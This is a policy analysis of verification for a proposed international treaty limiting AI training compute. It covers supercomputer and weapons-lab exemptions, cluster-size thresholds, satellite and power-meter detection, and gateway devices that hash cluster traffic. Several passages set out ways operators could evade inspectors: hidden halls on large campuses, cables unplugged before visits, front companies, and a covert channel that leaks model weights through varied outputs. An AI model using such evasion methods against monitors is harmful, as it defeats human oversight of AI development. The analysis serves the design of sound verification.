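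Those figures probably understate what the machines could do with a language model. The atomic model's irregular data keeps the chips waiting for memory, and the team measured 32-bit operations, which are slower than 16-bit ones. Today's scientific machines could easily exceed a strict limit like MIRI's but would be inconvenient for training a leading model.

### New machines built for AI

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first of two systems that AMD and the US Department of Energy are building for the Genesis Mission, the department's AI research program. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* gives its peak as 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits. Its peak at 64 bits, the traditional measure, is a modest 0.32 exaflops.

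Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year will go to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). AMD's half is large enough to matter:

1.75 million node-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^16 operations per second per node ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

At 40% of the 8-bit peak, that is about 10^26 operations a year, which is the threshold the 2023 order set for models. A treaty that exempted government laboratories would also exempt a chip company's work on a laboratory's machine.

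In October 2025, the Energy Department and NVIDIA announced Solstice, a much larger system of 100,000 Blackwell chips planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. At the Blackwell rate used earlier, it would peak at about 10^21 operations per second at 4 bits. A Blackwell chip is about a quarter as fast at 16 bits, so Solstice would reach about 2.5 × 10^20 at that precision, still well over the American threshold. Once it is running, an exemption for government science would leave one of the world's larger AI clusters outside the treaty.

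The EU's "AI factories" give startups and researchers access to AI computing at public supercomputing centers, and the European Commission has proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe's public machines are relatively easy to count. Every operating supercomputer of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing partnership, is on the TOP500 list, according to hpc.ipb.ac.rs' *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), a summary from a Belgrade physics institute.

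### Chinese machines outside the rankings

China's presence on the TOP500 has shrunk quickly. It had 46 systems in June 2025, down from 63 six months earlier, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot*. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), which cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Old machines drop off the list as the performance needed to qualify rises, and China has submitted few new ones.

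Submission to the TOP500 list is voluntary, so a country with few entries may still have many supercomputers. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported in November 2025 that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part. LineShine, a Chinese system, then appeared on the list in June 2026. In its November edition, TOP500 (2026) said that nobody had reported any other big system from China.

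The ranking can miss machines as large as CNIS. The paper on the atomic model describes 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, which gives a 64-bit peak of 1.47 exaflops. El Capitan and Frontier achieve about two thirds of their peaks on HPL, and at that rate CNIS would place fifth or sixth in the world. Outsiders know its size because scientists described the hardware in their published results, and a machine used for secret work would have no such paper.

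The TOP500 list would be a useful check on American and European declarations but a weak one on Chinese declarations, and negotiators should not assume that the declarations they receive would match it. This difference may make American officials reluctant to accept an exemption that both sides could use.

### Does "for training AI" exempt a climate machine?

The phrase "for training AI" in the 2023 order could refer to what the hardware can do or to what its owner intends. On the second reading, a climate center that built a very large machine to forecast the weather would not have to report it.

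The better reading is that the order covers the climate center's cluster, because the phrase qualifies a cluster's "theoretical maximum" capacity, which doesn't depend on the owner's plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 version reads "for AI training, without sparsity", and "without sparsity" is plainly an instruction on how to count. The Bureau also said in its Federal Register notice that it wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" large models, as well as from those already developing them. President Trump revoked the order before anyone tested the argument.

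The phrase "for training AI" can be read as limiting the count to arithmetic that developers can train with. Aurora passes 10^20 operations per second only on 8-bit integers. Developers normally train with floating-point numbers, so an official could reasonably leave the integer rate out, even though the order mentions "integer or floating-point operations". A supercomputer used for climate modelling would fall outside the definition only if its chips were slow at low-precision arithmetic, which is uncommon among new machines. A treaty could avoid the argument by replacing "for training AI" with a list of number formats.

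Scientific machines rarely have one purpose, which would complicate a purpose test. Researchers trained the Lucie 7B language model on Jean Zay, a supercomputer France runs for its scientists. The run lasted about three months and used 574,564 H100-hours, roughly 5% of the annual capacity of the machine's H100 section. A "primary purpose" test would have exempted the machine, since about 95% of that section's time was available for other work.

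The usual estimate for a language model, six operations per parameter for each training token, gives the size of the run:

6 × 7 billion parameters × 2.3 trillion tokens ≈ 10^23 operations

That is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring and a tenth of the level it would ban. It is also about 5% of what the chips could have done in the same hours at their 16-bit peak, though those hours may include tests and restarts. Inspectors who compare reported work with peak capacity should expect low percentages from honest scientific users.

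Climate research increasingly uses AI. Dongarra describes a global simulation on LineShine in which AI models replace some of the physics and reduce the computation required by 62%. The project uses an AI model of the atmosphere with a resolution of 1 km. An inspector who knew only that LineShine was used for climate research would therefore know very little about whether it trains AI models.

### Research centers and government bodies under the 2024 rule

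The 2024 proposed rule had no exemption for research. It defined "company" to include nonprofit groups, and gave academic institutions and research centers as examples. The "covered U.S. persons" who had to report included organizations formed under federal or state law. A private university would therefore have had to report a large enough cluster, and a state university most likely would have too.

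Whether the rule covered federal agencies is harder to establish, because it never names them. The case for including them rests on the regulations the rule would have joined. In eCFR's *§ 702.6 Definitions*, "person" expressly includes the US government and its departments, and the definitions apply throughout that part of the regulations. An agency is also arguably an "entity" organized under US law.

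The case against reading the rule to cover government bodies seems stronger. The Bureau wrote a new term with its own definition and left government bodies out, although the existing definition a few lines away included them. It justified the rule as a survey of the industrial base, and it described every organization then over the thresholds as a well-resourced technology company. Steptoe's commentary does not discuss government bodies.

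The US government owns many national laboratories, including Livermore, but contractors run them. A contractor is a separate organization under US law, so the Commerce Department's rule could have applied to it even if the Energy Department itself was exempt. The Energy Department's glossary, DOE's *Person*, counts the operations of such laboratories under "corporation", but that definition does not govern the Commerce rule. However, a contractor could have argued that it never came "into possession" of a machine the government owned.

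The 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, covered "other organizations or entities" and also did not mention agencies. Its clause on safety testing guidelines made an exception for AI in "national security systems", but its clause on clusters did not. This suggests that the drafters did not mean to exempt security work from cluster reporting, though they may not have considered it. The missing exception mattered little, because the reports would have gone from one part of the US government to another. Under a treaty, they would go to an international body with Chinese and Russian members.

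### Weapons laboratories

TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan's site as "DOE/NNSA/LLNL". NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992 and now relies on simulations to judge whether aging warheads would still work. El Capitan is also used for open science. IT Brief New Zealand reports that it supports simulations of earthquakes and tsunamis.

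Governments have good reasons to keep inspectors away from a supercomputer used for nuclear weapons work. A record of its jobs, with their sizes, dates and memory use, might show which warheads are causing concern or what a new design involves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, so an inspector from a state without them must not come away with design information.

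However, a weapons laboratory would also be an excellent place to break an AI treaty. It already has guards, secrecy rules, a large power supply and staff who know how to run tens of thousands of chips, all of which a state would want for a forbidden training run.

Giving national laboratories no exemption is the most secure option, and it avoids arguments over which laboratories qualify. But the United States and China, the two states whose participation matters most, both simulate nuclear weapons. They would probably refuse to sign a treaty that required full inspection of their laboratories, and the treaty would then lose its coverage of the commercial data centers where almost all the computing is. Strict rules for El Capitan, which has 45,000 H100-equivalents, would not be worth losing access to more than a million at one commercial site.

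Exempting machines by purpose is the weakest option, because an exempt machine can switch from warhead work to language models between one job and the next, and outsiders would have no way to notice. This weakness grows as laboratories buy machines like Lux and Solstice. The exemption would spare weapons designers and climate scientists from inspections aimed at others. Its supporters might cite the CWC, which permits civilian chemical work, but the CWC is a precedent for requiring declarations from everyone.

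A treaty could instead require states to declare weapons laboratories but exempt them from routine inspection. The cost to the United States would be small, because El Capitan's location, chip type and power use are already public. The treaty body would learn how much computing sat outside its supervision, and a machine missing from the declaration would be a breach. The objection is that nobody would check what the declared machine did. How much that matters depends on the treaty's limit on training. Suppose each state could keep up to 50,000 H100-equivalents in such laboratories:

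50,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 40% ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations per second

- A run of 10^24 operations, banned under MIRI's draft, would take 14 hours.
- A run of 10^26 would take 58 days.
- A run of 10^27, Aguirre's limit, would take about 19 months.

A cap of that size would therefore offer fair protection under Aguirre's proposal but none under MIRI's. It would also need a check on the number of chips.

Managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors see, could let inspectors check a weapons laboratory's computers without seeing the jobs they run. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections allow a host to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to a sample of buildings. At a weapons laboratory, inspectors might count shrouded racks, open a few at random to confirm the chip type, and check which cables leave the building.

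The approach has a serious limit when inspectors need to examine the computer itself. Chips keep no trace of past jobs, so inspectors at El Capitan would need the logs to learn what had run, and the logs are what the laboratory most needs to protect. Software that reported only the total operations in each job might help, but the laboratory would worry that it leaked more, and the inspectors would worry that the laboratory had altered it.

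The most promising approach seems to be to require a declaration, cap the total capacity exempt from routine inspection, and use managed access to count the chips. Universities and civilian research centers would have no special status, since they publish much of their work and have fewer secrets to protect. Laboratories that want to train large models could use a separate machine, such as Solstice, that inspectors can examine like any commercial cluster.

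The cap would still depend on the managed visits, because a power meter outside the fence would not show whether the laboratory had replaced the chips. The laboratory could run nearly 12,000 Rubin chips on the 29.7 MW that El Capitan draws for the HPL benchmark, which would give it more than twice the machine's present TPP.

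## How low a threshold can go and what outsiders can check

A low threshold covers more of the world's AI chips, but it requires states to declare sites that other countries are unlikely to find on their own. Thresholds in the drafts range from 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's agreement to about 101,000 in the American texts.

### Why MIRI chose 16

The figure follows from the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that a small group of H100s would train on 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed:

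16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 50% ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, the group would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring starts, and two years to reach the banned total of 10^24. MIRI accepts that people could do the smaller run on undeclared chips, because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. It hopes a two-year wait would deter most people from the larger one.

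Cost was another reason for setting the limit at 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old game consoles.

MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It describe data centers with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy. MIRI is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expects that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. It acknowledges that a limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce, and chose that number partly because a lower limit would be even harder. Even so, it thinks the limit might have to drop to eight.

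The threshold would have to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a limit of 16 would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years. They therefore combine the limit with a ban on research into more efficient methods. Without the ban, they expect ordinary consumer computers to eventually become dangerous.

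MIRI suggests that states could bring clusters under supervision in stages, largest first. Scher and colleagues set out one schedule:

- Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day
- Clusters above 1,000 by day 10
- Clusters above 100 by day 100
- All clusters above 16 within two years

The largest clusters can reach a banned total fastest, and Scher and colleagues believe these clusters hold the vast majority of chips. But the last stage conflicts with the draft treaty, which gives states 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility. MIRI acknowledges that staging also gives a state more time to hide chips. As a precedent for working within such limits, MIRI cites the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

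### The case for a higher line

Someone who thinks today's leading models are safe enough could argue that a threshold of 16 H100s is far too low. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would need 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 64 would need 50 years. MIRI answers that future methods will make much smaller runs dangerous, which is why its proposal bans runs above 10^24 operations. A group of 64 H100s could perform that many in six months. The disagreement is therefore more about how large a training run the treaty should allow than about clusters.

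The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each total, using MIRI's assumptions about speed.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

A treaty that banned only training runs above 10^26 FLOP could exempt clusters of a few hundred chips. If it banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, it would have to cover clusters of 100 chips, because they could finish a banned run in four months.

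Baker and colleagues argue for covering only the largest sites. Their study starts at thousands of chips, but they suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical, since leading developers were already working near that scale in early 2025. A lower threshold would burden smaller users and require more exact methods. Inspectors often rely on random samples and estimates, so they may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

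Baker and colleagues also doubt that any limit on computing can work indefinitely, because chips keep getting faster and more plentiful. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap. They concede that a high threshold could miss a dangerous model that doesn't need many chips to run.

### What outsiders can find

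Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of chips already under supervision, bringing newly made chips under supervision, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the threshold falls. Inspectors can watch a known chip whatever the size of its cluster, and they can follow new chips from the factory because few companies make the essential parts and equipment. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, for example, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

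A small hidden site, by contrast, looks like any other building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
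| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would stand out. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container.

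In the direct test of this limit, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to locate the boundary precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000 figure is based on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

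Electricity records are of limited help in finding clusters, because other industries also draw a steady 10 MW and an operator with its own generators may not appear in the records at all.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. If a state is actively concealing a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They use production figures to set a rough ceiling of about a million chips. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of those. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the ceiling is not absurdly high.

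Epoch AI's catalog of data centers covered only large, visible sites, so the 85% of chips it did not locate are not necessarily hidden.

Declarations can work for clusters too small for satellites to see. A government can require its companies to report their clusters, and check the reports against sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is harder when a government undermines its own search. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, they give satellites and power monitoring no role, and other countries would depend mainly on sales records, informants and watching the black market. A limit of 16 chips therefore seems enforceable against a company whose government wants to enforce it, but not against a state determined to evade it.

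### How many sites each threshold would cover

Nobody has published a count of AI sites by size. The table gives two rough calculations from the world's 20.2 million AI chips, treating each as one H100. The maximum assumes that every site is just big enough to count. The estimate assumes that chips are spread evenly over sizes, so that sites with 1,000 to 10,000 chips hold as many chips in total as sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and so on from 16 chips up to a million:

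Sites above a given size ≈ 20.2 million ÷ ln(1,000,000 ÷ 16) ÷ size ≈ 1.8 million ÷ size

| Threshold, H100-equivalents | Maximum number of sites | Estimated number of sites | Estimated share of chips covered | Data centers of all kinds with that much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 million | 100,000 | 100% | No count |
| 1,000 | 20,200 | 2,000 | 63% | 335 to 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 200 | 42% | 335 to 1,325 |
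| 100,000 | 202 | 20 | 21% | No count |

The last column uses a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The estimate includes data centers with no AI chips, probably misses many Chinese ones, and predates most of today's large AI sites. The range for 1,000 is wide because Pilz and Heim gave counts for only two cutoffs, sites above 10 MW and sites above 0.1 MW.

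The table's estimates are accurate only to within a factor of several. They probably understate the share of chips in large sites and therefore overstate the number of small clusters. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's data held about 4.4 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, more than a fifth of the 20.2 million world total, though that total had presumably grown by then.

Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A threshold of 10,000 chips would probably cover fewer sites than that, while a threshold of 1,000 would probably cover more, though inspectors could still sample them. With a threshold of 16, inspectors could not regularly visit every site. MIRI proposes moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into larger, monitored data centers, where their owners could keep using them remotely. This would leave fewer sites to inspect, but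 someone would first have to find the small clusters.

### Counting chips and reading meters

Capacity is the easiest test to check at a declared site. Inspectors can count the racks, open some of the servers and compare serial numbers with the state's register. They don't need to open them all. Suppose a state declares 12,500 servers of eight H100s each, but 1% of the servers really hold faster chips. An inspector who opens 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one:

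1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An operator could get the same chips counted twice by moving them between visits. MIRI's draft would require 14 days' notice of any transfer and let inspectors watch it. Tamper-evident cameras, which the IAEA already uses, would help catch transfers that the state did not report.

Counting also misses chips in rooms that inspectors never enter. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how many chips each owner bought and tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Auditors could check whether a company's spending matches the equipment it declares. A company can forge its accounts, but everyone who knew would have to stay silent.

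Power readings can reveal extra chips, or work that the operator has not reported. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs:

- Declared jobs ran more slowly than they should have.
- The chips used more power than those jobs needed.
- The pattern of power use did not match the jobs.

An operator's best cover story would be that its software is inefficient. To challenge that claim, inspectors would need to know how fast each job should run, and Baker and colleagues list working this out as an unsolved research problem.

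Meters also have a margin of error. If it were 5% at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. That matters little if the treaty's threshold is 100,000 chips, but it is more than 300 times MIRI's limit. More sensors would narrow the margin. Baker and colleagues say the best results may require one for every chip, which means millions of devices.

Small omissions can also add up. Under a threshold of 10,000 chips, a state might hide 6,000 in an undeclared building and use another 6,000 chips' worth of unreported computing at declared sites. Neither omission would reach the threshold alone. Baker and colleagues propose making each check sensitive to half the overall threshold, so inspectors would look for anything above 5,000 chips in both places.

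### Tracing cables

An inspector can follow a cable, read the speed of the ports at each end and compare the result with the links the state declared. Proving that a link does not exist is much harder, because a technician can unplug a cable before a visit and reconnect it afterwards.

The operator may not need a special cable, because low-communication training methods can work over an ordinary internet line. Nearly every data center has such a line for legitimate reasons, so an inspector who found one could not tell from it whether two sites were training one model together.

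Inspectors would need to know what data the line carried. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between machines so that inspectors can compare it with the declared jobs. Taps between servers miss the traffic inside each server, and recording all of that internal traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Encrypted data would also be useless to inspectors unless the operator shared the keys.

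### Monitoring the outside link

A tap on the site's connection to the outside world avoids the redesign. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every data line between an AI cluster and the outside. It would work in four steps:

1. The device computes a hash of the data passing through and sends only the hash to the inspectors. (A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, and from which nobody can work out the data.)
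2. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the computation to check the operator's account of it, without showing the data to the inspectors.

If the operator altered its records, they would no longer match the hashes. Inspectors who checked 3,200 records chosen at random would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported 0.1% of its records. Optical splitters would give both sides a copy of the signals, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

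A treaty could give inspectors a boundary they can check by defining a declared cluster as all the machines that can reach the outside world only through a listed set of gateways. Inspectors would then confirm that every outgoing line had a gateway device on it, and would not have to decide whether a link was fast enough to count. A link to a hall across town would either pass through a gateway, where inspectors could ask about its traffic, or be a violation in itself. This would give them some evidence for MIRI's test of whether distant chips work together, which is otherwise very hard to apply.

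The method covers only declared sites, so it cannot determine which sites a state must declare. An operator could also still run a secret job inside the cluster, because the method aims only to stop the results from leaving. That works only if the results have no other way out, such as a hidden radio or a signal sent along the power line. Cankaya and colleagues leave to others the physical monitoring needed to rule out such routes.

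An operator could also hide information in a model's answers to customers, because repeated runs of the same model can differ slightly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token:

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 Mbit/s

This channel is fast enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, but it has only a fifth of the 0.2 Gbit/s that two halls would need to jointly train a trillion-parameter model using heavy compression. The estimate is also a worst case, since it assumes that all 200,000 chips are answering customers, which would leave none for the secret training. Software that gives identical results on every run would shrink the channel further.

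No one has yet tested the complete device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so governments could find out cheaply whether it works.

### Checking the location

Inspectors on site know where a building is and can compare the campus with the state's map and satellite images. A state is therefore more likely to leave a room off the plans than to mislead inspectors about a building's location. IAEA inspectors look for hidden rooms and pipes in nuclear plants, partly by visiting during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers.

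A large declared campus would be a good place to hide an undeclared cluster. A 10 MW hall needs only about 2,000 square meters, and on a 100 MW campus its cooling equipment would be hard to distinguish from the rest. Meters on the main power supply would probably show the extra power use, but only if inspectors had found every supply line and generator.

An operator could also build a data center underground or under the sea, where Baker and colleagues note that satellites would struggle to find it. But only a few companies have experience building underwater, so an undersea project would have witnesses.

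Chips could in principle report their own location through their built-in software. Scher and colleagues consider this useful mainly against individuals and small groups, because owners can refuse the software update this requires and a government could probably defeat it.

### Checking who is in control

Physical inspection helps least with the test of control. Inspectors can learn from leases, purchase records and cloud contracts which company signed each one, but they cannot tell from these documents whether two companies with separate names are following the same instructions. A state could put 60,000 chips in each of two cities, under two such companies, and every contract would be genuine.

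This is a particular problem for Baker and colleagues' definition, which counts chips in many places as one cluster when a single entity controls them. The definition needs no test of distance or link speed, but inspectors can apply it to the two cities only if they can show that one entity controls the chips in both.

The best evidence would probably come from staff. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, and note that many people work on a leading model. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini has 1,254. A government could still confine a secret project to a small, carefully vetted group, which would shrink further if AI systems did more of the engineering. Small sites, which are the hardest to see by satellite, also need fewer staff, so inspectors would have fewer potential informants there.
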